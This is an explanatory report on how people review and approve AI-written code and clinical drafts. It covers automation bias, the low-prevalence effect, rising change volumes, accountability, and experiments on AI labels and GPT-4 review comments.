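# Accountability for approving AI-written code and documents

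## What a reviewer is asked to do when AI wrote the work

Organisations that write software, treat patients or file court papers usually have a reviewer check work before it is used. The approval is the recorded act, such as a click or a signature, that lets the work through. Until a few years ago, a reviewer could assume that another person had written the work. Now it is often drafted by an AI system, a program that produces text or code from a written request, and the person who made the request may also approve the result. This change can affect how many errors reviewers catch, how tiring and how careful the checking is, and who is accountable when a fault gets through.

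Code and documents travel to approval by different routes, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

### The route of a code change

A programmer who wants to fix a fault copies the team's shared code, edits the copy and tries it out. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her edits to the main code. The request shows every line she added or removed. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the lines, comments on some of them and waits for answers or corrections. Once the colleague is satisfied and approves the change, one of the two merges it into the main code. The new version goes out to users, often to a small group first, so that the team can reverse it if something breaks. A fault that was present during review and still reaches users is called an escaped defect.

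Coding agents are AI systems that write and change code over many steps and can open pull requests themselves. At the companies that use them most, changes now go through more steps before they are merged. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, described how it reviews changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. A Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, lists the stages. Claude runs the tests, and another agent that starts afresh reads the change. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, further agents vote on each finding, and a separate automated review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier (a program that sorts changes into categories) sets a risk level, which determines how many people must approve the change. Changes to documentation or wording need no human approval if they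 pass the automated checks, ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest code needs two people's. Anthropic's staff usually use new behaviour before the public does.

### The route of a document

Suppose a patient writes through her hospital's website to ask whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. If the hospital uses a drafting tool, the tool sends her question and parts of her medical record to a language model, which drafts a reply and leaves it in the doctor's inbox. The doctor reads the draft and can edit it or throw it away. The doctor approves the reply by pressing send.

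A doctor's AI-drafted reply to a patient lacks many of the safeguards around a code change. No test can check whether the reply works, no colleague reviews it, and the doctor cannot reverse it once the patient has acted on it. Unlike code, these replies also had no reviewer when the doctor typed them herself, so the drafting tool has made her a reviewer without adding a second person. Legal filings and manufacturing procedures fall between these two cases because a second person often signs them, but they cannot be run like code.

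### What review was for

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces how programmers have checked each other's work, from the formal, in-person code inspections of the 1970s, through pair programming (two people writing code together) in the 1990s and 2000s, to today's written comments on a web page.

Code review has always had purposes beyond the obvious one of finding defects. Summarising earlier research, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge, training newcomers, keeping up with what the rest of the team is doing, and governance. Governance here largely means keeping a record of who agreed to what. Dorner and colleagues likewise describe review as a way for teams to distribute and reinforce responsibility.

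In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) gives the practical case for spreading knowledge. He asks how the engineer on call will repair a change at two in the morning if the person who submitted it cannot explain why it works.

Machines can take over much of the search for defects, but it is harder to see how they could spread knowledge through a team, because the team doesn't learn what an automated check finds until somebody reads it. Anthropic's Claude Code team appears to accept this loss of shared knowledge. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, roughly 90% of which Claude now writes. Nobody held the whole of a large codebase in mind before AI either, but each part usually had somebody who knew it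 well, generally the person who wrote it.

### What the author knew

A small change to an online shop's software illustrates what a human author knows about her own code. The shop sends payment requests to the bank and sometimes gets no reply. A programmer first plans to have the software resend the request after five seconds, but realises that the bank may have taken the money even though its reply was lost, in which case resending would charge the customer twice. So she gives each payment a unique number, which lets the bank recognise a repeat and ignore it.

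The finished change might be twenty lines long. A reviewer can see that every payment carries a number, but not the five-second version, because the author deleted it. Unless she wrote down why, he has to work out for himself what the number guards against. She knows because she did the work, and that knowledge stays useful after the review. If a colleague wants to remove the number a year later to tidy the code, she can object.

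If a coding agent writes the same twenty lines, it may well produce the same safeguard, but no person will have worked through the reasoning behind it. The requester, who asked the agent for the work, knows only what she asked for and what she has since read.

Say that somebody understands the change if they can explain why the number is there and what would go wrong without it. The count of such people then depends on the arrangement:

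| Arrangement | People on the record | Most who may understand the change | Fewest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human author plus reviewer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Requester plus independent reviewer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Requester alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 1 in the top row is an assumption, since people pasted in code they did not understand long before AI, but it is a fairly safe one. With a requester and an independent reviewer, the count can fall to zero without either person acting in bad faith. The requester passes the agent's work along because a colleague will check it, and the colleague skims it because the requester has presumably checked it already. The record still shows two names, just as it would if a human author had written the change.

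A careful requester can do much better than the minimum. If she settled the design before the agent started, she knows the rejected alternatives as well as any author would. Osmani recommends that every pull request include its purpose, proof that it works, its level of risk, which parts AI generated, and where the reviewer should look hardest. He thinks anyone who cannot provide this does not understand the change well enough to ask for approval. He also observes that reviewers now examine the plan or conversation behind a change as well as the code, which recovers some of the missing reasons.

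The requester's double role also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found that only the requester had examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in their sample of public projects. Whether agents' work got more or less independent review than human work depended on whether they counted the requester as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

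Some companies want the requester to work alone more often. @IT reports that the Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who may be the change's own author, as long as reversals and incidents do not increase. In some regulated industries, that goal could conflict with separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it.

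### How much of the code AI writes

The best-known figures come from companies that build and sell these systems, and nobody outside those companies has checked them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ’26* on 22 April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic has since claimed in a filing for its stock-market listing that Claude made more than 90% of contributions in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

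Each company's figure also depends on what it counts. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) put the share at 3%, counting the characters in suggestions that programmers accepted as they typed. Two years later, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported 50% in *AI in software engineering at Google*. They divided the accepted characters by the sum of accepted and hand-typed characters, leaving out anything programmers had pasted. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives Google's figure for October 2024 as 25%. The use of AI at Google surely did not halve in four months, so the 50% and 25% figures almost certainly measure different things. Pichai's post does not define its 75%, so readers cannot tell which of those two figures it continues.

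Anthropic defines its 80% in a footnote as the share of lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. It calls this figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools, not people. The 90% in the filing is vaguer. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much generated code reaches production without human editing.

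"Written by AI" means roughly that a model produced the characters. It doesn't specify who decided what to build or whether anyone read the result. "Approved by engineers" is similarly vague, since an engineer can approve work after studying it for an hour or glancing at it. The share of code a model wrote also doesn't measure its share of the labour. Favaro and Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they add that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

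These companies are also a poor guide to everyone else. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States, and less in other countries. That estimate is an outside measurement of public code, and it is already old for such a fast-moving field.

Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai himself has since called the 75% figure "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. He prefers to cite outcomes. In the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, he said, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that these numbers cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI, or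 whether it will last. The reversal figure also leaves out bad changes that nobody has noticed.

For a reviewer, the volume probably matters more than the percentage. Anthropic's main code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT. Reviewing time cannot grow that much. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies between December 2024 and November 2025. The developers reported a median of about three hours of review a week, and 47% expected to spend more within five years. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

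### Accountability, liability and blame

People who ask who is responsible for an approved error may be asking about accountability, liability or blame. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm. Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong.

Suppose the doctor sends the drafted reply, and its wrong advice about ibuprofen harms the patient's kidneys. The doctor is accountable, meaning her employer or the medical regulator can require her to explain why she sent it. The hospital may be liable for compensation, even if no manager saw the message. Blame may fall on someone else, perhaps whoever decided that she should clear sixty drafts between appointments. Software teams often deliberately separate accountability from blame. When the Claude Code team investigates an incident,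 for example, it asks which layer of checking should have caught the problem.

None of the three transfers easily to the AI system that wrote the work, because a program has no money of its own to pay with and no licence to lose. Dorner and colleagues also say that tools cannot bear responsibility. They see a difficulty for reviewers when AI writes the code, flags the defects and proposes the repairs, because developers stay formally accountable while it becomes less clear who is evaluating the work. Some of their respondents expected companies to keep human review partly to avoid lawsuits. A company could do that just by having someone sign off, even if that person was in no position to find problems.

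How much an approval is worth therefore depends on whether reviewers find as many of the faults in AI-written work as in a colleague's, and on which faults they miss. It also depends on how fatigue affects them, including whether they read the fortieth draft of the day as carefully as the first. When a missed defect does harm, somebody has to decide whether the person who approved the work should be held responsible, and whether it matters that she had little chance of spotting the defect.

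## Why people miss errors when they check machine output

Psychologists studied people who check machines long before language models existed. Their subjects included radar operators, pilots, radiologists and airport screeners, and no one in the founding experiments was reading code or prose. The research is still relevant to AI-written code and documents because it identifies several ways a capable checker can miss an error despite doing her best. Each finding is more likely to apply the more closely the original task resembles a review.

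### Letting the aid do the checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can cause errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when someone follows a machine's wrong advice although better information was available. A code reviewer makes an error of omission if she misses a security hole because the automated scan found nothing, and an error of commission if she accepts a coding agent's mistaken fix without comparing it with the surrounding code.

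*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick in a simulated cockpit to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

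Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid, who had to watch the gauges anyway, missed only 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in it does not explain these errors. They knew it made mistakes but still often failed to look at the gauges.

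The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid helped on the many events it got right, but on the few it got wrong, it caused errors that unaided students hardly ever made. Whether the aid is worth using depends on the consequences of the missed events. A company that looks only at average quality could easily overlook the new errors.

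In a 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. A programmer who reviews an agent's changes between stretches of her own work is in much the same position, as is a doctor who approves AI-written drafts between patients.

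Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, say that time pressure and heavy workloads also make automation bias more likely among doctors. They add that hospitals can reduce this bias but cannot reliably remove it. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient's chest pain. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition and 11% for a group of rarer ones combined, so she treats the most likely one. The patient turns out to have one of the rare conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. If the system is better than she is on average, accepting its advice is usually sensible, which makes it hard for her to recognise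 when it isn't.

The students in the cockpit experiment had reliable information in front of them and did not consult it, as can happen in code review. They needed only to glance at a gauge, whereas a reviewer may need half an hour to work out whether a change is sound, so reviewers are probably more tempted to skip the check. Having another AI system do the check may not remove the problem, since Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models auditing code accepted false assurances of safety more readily than false alarms.

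### Long watches and rare faults

During the Second World War, radar operators missed faint signals late in their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. For two hours, his observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half-hour and did not recover during the session.

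Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, so an observer whose attention drifted could not look again. Code stays on the screen, so a reviewer who loses concentration can reread the passage if she notices the lapse. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between Mackworth's task and medical screening, where an image remains until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's task is closer to watching a coding agent and having to stop it before it runs a harmful command. Habituation, in which scrutiny falls after repeated exposure to similar work, is more relevant to ordinary review, and researchers have since measured it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

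Even a fresh observer misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of displays contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

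The usual explanation for missed errors is that people learn how long a search is worth continuing, so if they rarely find anything, they give up sooner and leave more of the image unexamined. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed.

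Even experienced professionals miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancers were common. The images of the cancers were identical, so the difference cannot come from some cancers being harder to see.

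People also seem more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If code review works similarly, a reviewer who finds missing tests and confusing names every day could still overlook a payment fault that occurs once a year.

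Some obvious remedies have done little. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. A more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

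A more reliable AI system could therefore make each remaining fault harder to catch, though the total number that escape could still fall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's displays, people would miss about 35 tools if half the displays contained one (7% of 500) and about three if 1% did (30% of 10). The danger is that an organisation sees few faults, assumes that its reviewers would catch most of them, and so removes other protections.

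Code review only partly resembles visual search. An airport screener knows what a knife looks like, whereas a code reviewer often has to notice that something is missing, such as a check that nobody wrote. She may also read a faulty line carefully without recognising the fault. Most code changes give her something to comment on, so her search rarely comes up empty. The comparison seems stronger for serious faults, and for routine documents in which nearly every draft is acceptable.

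### The hardest part of the job, with less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She wrote about industrial processes, such as those in chemical plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operator, who also had to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

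Taking over from the automation is the hardest moment in the operator's work. She needs practised skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators used to gain both by running the plant by hand, but the automation now does that. An operator who rarely touches the controls must therefore handle the worst situations with less practice than her predecessors had. Strauch, reviewing the influence of Bainbridge's paper decades later, says it described a fundamental change in the operator's role and links its predictions to later accidents.

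The argument applies fairly directly to a programmer who spends her week approving an agent's changes. When the agent produces a fault it cannot repair, she has to diagnose it in code she did not write, and she is less practiced at writing code than she once was. Today's experienced reviewers mostly learned by writing code themselves, so any loss of skill would probably appear first in people now starting their careers.

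Bainbridge's argument is based on experience of industrial systems rather than an experiment, and it applies less well to code review than to plant control. A plant operator may have minutes to respond, while a reviewer can normally set a change aside until the next day. Reading code is also practice, unlike watching a dial. Nobody can tell from the theory alone how much a person must write to remain a good reader. The comparison is closest for an engineer on call during a failure, who has little time and must both understand the system and change it.

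### Faults that look like good work

Automation bias and the low-prevalence effect would apply to almost any machine output. Diomidis Spinellis, who writes about software engineering, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that a language model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong, because the model generates a series of probable next tokens (small pieces of text). He contrasts this with human programmers' errors, which have many causes, from slips of attention to overconfidence, and which a reviewer can often catch by thinking differently from the author.

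We can use his list of human errors to test the contrast. The examples in this table are illustrative, and the last column shows what a reviewer could notice from the code alone.

| Human error | Example | Visible cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The author copies a block of code and forgets to change one name | The wrong name |
| Lapse | She is interrupted and never writes the error handling | An unfinished section, perhaps with a reminder to return |
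| Cognitive overload | She loses track of the design and adds one special case after another | Clumsy, repetitive code |
| Gap in knowledge | She does not know that a bank may take a payment and then lose its reply | None: the code that resends the payment looks tidy |
| Ambiguous specification | She reads "monthly" as every 30 days, but the customer meant the first of the month | None, unless the reviewer knows what the customer wanted |
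| Confirmation bias | She tests only the cases she expects to work | Few: the tests that exist all pass |

Only some human errors leave visible signs, and automated tools catch many of those before a reviewer sees the change. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects many wrong names, for example. Reviewers already face many human errors that look correct, so the gap between human and AI-written code is probably narrower than Spinellis suggests.

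Uniform polish could still make it harder for reviewers to tell where to look for errors. An awkward passage in a colleague's work often shows where the colleague struggled and the reviewer should slow down. The reviewer may also know that this colleague is careful with databases but new to payments. A language model can write the part it got wrong as smoothly as the rest. This may be a bigger problem for documents, which can't be checked with a compiler. Typing errors or an unfinished sentence in a doctor's own hurried reply may prompt her to reread it, but an AI-drafted reply can read smoothly even when the dose is wrong.

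Spinellis also worries that reviewers misjudge their own understanding. He argues that without AI, a programmer who does not understand unfamiliar code will usually fail when she tries to change it, and this failure acts as a check on her understanding. When an agent writes the change and the tests pass, she can approve it while wrongly believing that she understands it. He cites experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. Code that is easy to read may encourage the same mistake.

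Programmers who pasted in code used to have to adjust it until it worked, and they learned something when it failed, although this never caught every error. Spinellis supports his case with established psychology but reports no measurements of code reviewers. A direct test would hide identical faults in rough and polished versions of the same code and compare how many reviewers found them in each version.

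### What happens when the number of changes doubles

Reviewers who have less time for each change can let more faults through, even if their skill and attention stay the same. A small calculation illustrates this with made-up numbers. No study has fitted its formula to the reviewers discussed here.

Let the chance that a reviewer finds a given fault in *t* minutes be

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where e is about 2.718 and τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how hard the fault is to find. With τ set at 30 minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the fault in half an hour. Every further minute helps, but by less than the one before.

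Suppose a team reviews 100 changes that contain 10 faults and spends 40 minutes on each change. The reviewers have a 74% chance of finding each fault, so about 2.6 faults escape. The team then adopts coding agents and receives 200 changes with the same fault rate, so there are 20 faults. Total reviewing time does not grow, so each change gets 20 minutes. The chance of finding each fault drops to 49%, and about 10.3 faults escape, nearly four times as many as before.

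The reviewers would also catch more faults than before, about 9.7 instead of 7.4, so a manager who counted only caught faults would conclude that review had improved.

Fewer faults per change, or automated tests that remove faults before anyone starts reading, would alter the result:

| Case | Faults at review | Minutes per change | Faults that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 changes | 10 | 40 | 2.6 |
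| 200 changes, same fault rate | 20 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 200 changes, with half the fault rate or tests that catch half the faults | 10 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 200 changes, half the fault rate, and reviewers who stop early | 10 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 200 changes, about a quarter of the fault rate | 5 | 20 | 2.6 |

To return to 2.6 escaped defects, the team would need to cut the fault rate by about three-quarters, or have better tests remove about three-quarters of the faults before review. With reading alone, reviewers would need about 61 minutes per change, roughly three times the original total.

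The fourth row allows for the low-prevalence effect, in which reviewers who find fewer faults stop looking sooner. Better tests could create a different problem by removing mainly the easy faults. If the 10 remaining faults took twice as long to find (τ = 60 minutes), 7.2 would again escape, even if reviewers spent the full 20 minutes. Plausible-looking code would have a similar effect. In the original case, with 100 changes reviewed for 40 minutes each, raising τ from 30 to 45 minutes increases escaped defects from 2.6 to 4.1.

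The formula leaves out fatigue, which would make the results worse. It also leaves out differences between changes, which could make the results better if the team spent its time on the changes most likely to have faults. Finally, it assumes that enough reading will reveal any fault. If some faults depend on facts the reviewer doesn't have, such as how a particular bank behaves, extra minutes will find fewer faults than the formula implies.

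### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

Organisations often respond to careless checking by making someone accountable for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether this works in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using students, a simulated flight and an imperfect aid. They held some students accountable and varied which part of their performance the students had to answer for.

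Students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for response speed, or for keeping the symbol on its moving target, did not bring the same improvement. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed the omissions to lapses in vigilance. They attributed the commissions partly to students not taking in the contrary information and partly to students believing the aid's judgement was better than their own.

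One possible explanation for this pattern is that students prepared for the question they expected to face. Someone who must defend a decision as correct has a reason to check the gauges, because "the aid told me to" is a weak defence when the gauges showed otherwise. Accountability for speed can instead reward the shortcut that produces automation bias, because following the aid is usually quicker than checking the gauges.

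A reviewer faces conflicting pressures when she is formally accountable for quality but her manager mainly sees how many changes are waiting. The manager can see a delay the same day, while a missed defect may appear months later, if anyone discovers it at all. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. A reviewer whose colleagues are all waiting for a release similarly has a reason to judge the change acceptable.

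Other experiments give mixed support for accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

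Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots used airline-style automation, and imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots might do both. Pilots also routinely answer for their flying at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Doctors and senior engineers may likewise feel accountable already. If so, requiring another signature would affect them less than imposed accountability affected the students.

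Accountability in the laboratory was also unusually likely to encourage careful checking, because the experimenters knew the right response to every event and could score what participants did. Someone who approves a code change or a clinical letter usually hears nothing more about it, whether or not she read it closely.

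## Controlled experiments with programmers and doctors

Most participants in the older automation experiments were students watching gauges or searching through pictures. More recent experiments gave working programmers and doctors material much closer to what they approve at work. The experimenters either planted errors in the material or changed what reviewers believed about who wrote it. These experiments are a better guide to today's approvals, but several are very small, and none of the code experiments measured how well professionals find faults in code that an AI system actually wrote.

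### Code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether reviewers look at code differently when they think an AI system wrote it. People had written all the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects. The researchers deceived participants by labelling some passages as the output of CodeForgeAI, a chatbot they had invented.

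The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience in software. The researchers asked them to imagine a company that let staff use the chatbot if they labelled the results. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Two of the files contained labelled passages, which were highlighted. Each label gave the tool's name, the date and the prompt (the written request that had supposedly produced the code). The researchers rotated the labels, so only some participants saw a given passage with its label.

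An eye tracker below the screen recorded where each participant looked. Khojah and colleagues measured how long people spent on a passage by adding up the time in fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. They used the length of saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, as a measure of thoroughness, because longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

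Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the label. They spent about five extra seconds on six lines of nested conditions that otherwise took about 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complex passage of 25 lines. The label made almost no difference on short, simple passages. The main estimate of its effect on the length of the jumps was close to zero, with a plausible range from about 7% shorter to 11% longer.

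Many participants said afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on this code but did not read it more closely. This conclusion depends on using the length of eye jumps to measure care. A reviewer who stops at a line and thinks about it for ten seconds is arguably being thorough, even if her eyes move in the usual way. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs.

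The experiment cannot show whether the extra seconds helped, because the researchers did not score which faults each participant found. They planted faults in every file to make the task realistic, but told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

The interviews suggest that participants also differed in what they looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while 12 said they changed their criteria for labelled passages. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person would suggest that the author had a reason for it, but that the same code from an AI system would just look strange. That reaction is sensible when there is no human author who knows the reasons behind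 the code, but in this case a person had written it and may well have had a reason.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some compared it with the code to check whether the tool had followed it, and others read it as an explanation of what the code was for. Part of the extra time may therefore come from having a prompt to compare, or from the highlighting, rather than from suspicion of AI. Putting the same highlighted description above code labelled as a colleague's would help separate these explanations.

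### Belief about the author and faults in the code

Because the code was identical under both conditions, the only systematic difference was the label and what came with it. The design therefore suits testing whether reviewers treat work differently because they think AI produced it. Real AI-written and human-written code would also have differed in length, style, difficulty and kinds of fault, any of which could have changed how people read it.

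For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the faults that AI systems make are harder to find. People had written all the faulty code, and the label did not make any of the faults subtler or more plausible. The result is some help in deciding whether to label pull requests "AI-generated", but little help in estimating how many of an agent's mistakes will get past a team's reviewers.

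Other experiments with author labels recorded reviewers' decisions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

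Two smaller studies in the same summary did find effects. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 student participants that a language model had written the code, and those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted the machine's slightly less often than the others. The machine was an automatic repair tool from before the era of language models. Together, the experiments suggest that a label can attract attention, but they give little reason to expect it to change many approvals.

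Real AI-written code also probably differs from human code in ways that labeling code as AI-written cannot reproduce. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and leftover debugging code. It also contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Human code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain.

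Some of these differences could make a reviewer's job easier and others could make it harder. If Singh and colleagues are right that complexity leads developers to accept wrong code, simpler AI-written code should be easier to check, and leftover debugging lines are easy to spot. A security vulnerability can be much harder to see, because the code may do everything its user expects and fail only when somebody attacks it. The balance may also have shifted since 2025, because newer coding agents write much larger changes than the models of that time usually did.

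An experiment could settle the matter by giving reviewers faulty AI-written code and faulty human-written code and counting the faults they miss in each. Searches of recent preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist.

A study comparing how well reviewers catch faults in AI-written and human-written code would be difficult to design. Planting the same fault in both would allow a fair comparison, but it would leave out whatever is distinctive about the mistakes AI systems make on their own. If the experimenters instead used the mistakes each author naturally makes, they would keep that difference but could not tell whether reviewers missed a fault because of who wrote it or because it was hard to spot. A convincing study would probably need to do both.

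The closest available evidence on real AI mistakes comes from a study of beginners. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students on introductory courses short functions written by the model Code Llama, some of them incorrect. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. The faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, which undid the first step.

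The students had to work out what each function would return for three inputs, and they succeeded in 32.5% of 160 attempts. Zi and colleagues list automation bias among the causes, along with unfamiliar Python syntax and difficulties for students whose first language was not English. The study did not include comparable human-written functions, so the low score may mostly reflect how hard beginners find it to read any code. It also does not estimate how well professionals would do.

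### AI comments on the code

AI tools can also comment on a code change before or while a person reviews it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether such comments help experienced reviewers. The AI system wrote the comments and not the code, so the experiment is relevant to how reviewers use an AI's opinion.

Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. About a quarter to a third made the program do the wrong thing, and the rest made it harder to understand or maintain. The developers could run the programs and their tests.

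There were three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Some reviews started without comments, some started with comments by GPT-4, then a leading model, and the rest started with comments that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last set themselves to imitate a future tool that misses nothing, and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it. The developers thought that a tool had generated these comments too.

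| | No AI comments | GPT-4 comments | Perfect comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical (median) share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more problems but did not find more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3, giving the planted ones an average of 2.2 and the extra ones from GPT-4 an average of 1.6. One of GPT-4's extra comments only suggested that a passage could use more explanation. GPT-4 also missed some planted faults, including one that used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16).

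"Severe" is a relative term here, since many of the planted problems concerned the code's quality rather than its behaviour. The two raters also agreed only moderately, although they rarely gave the same problem opposite scores. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about dangerous bugs than a quick reading might suggest.

GPT-4's comments covered an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from those comments kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. Their final reviews typically covered 50% of the planted problems, so they had evidently found few more themselves. Other developers, who worked without any comments, also found half. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments included an average of about 4.7 problems that the developers had added themselves, compared with 7.7 in reviews that started from nothing.

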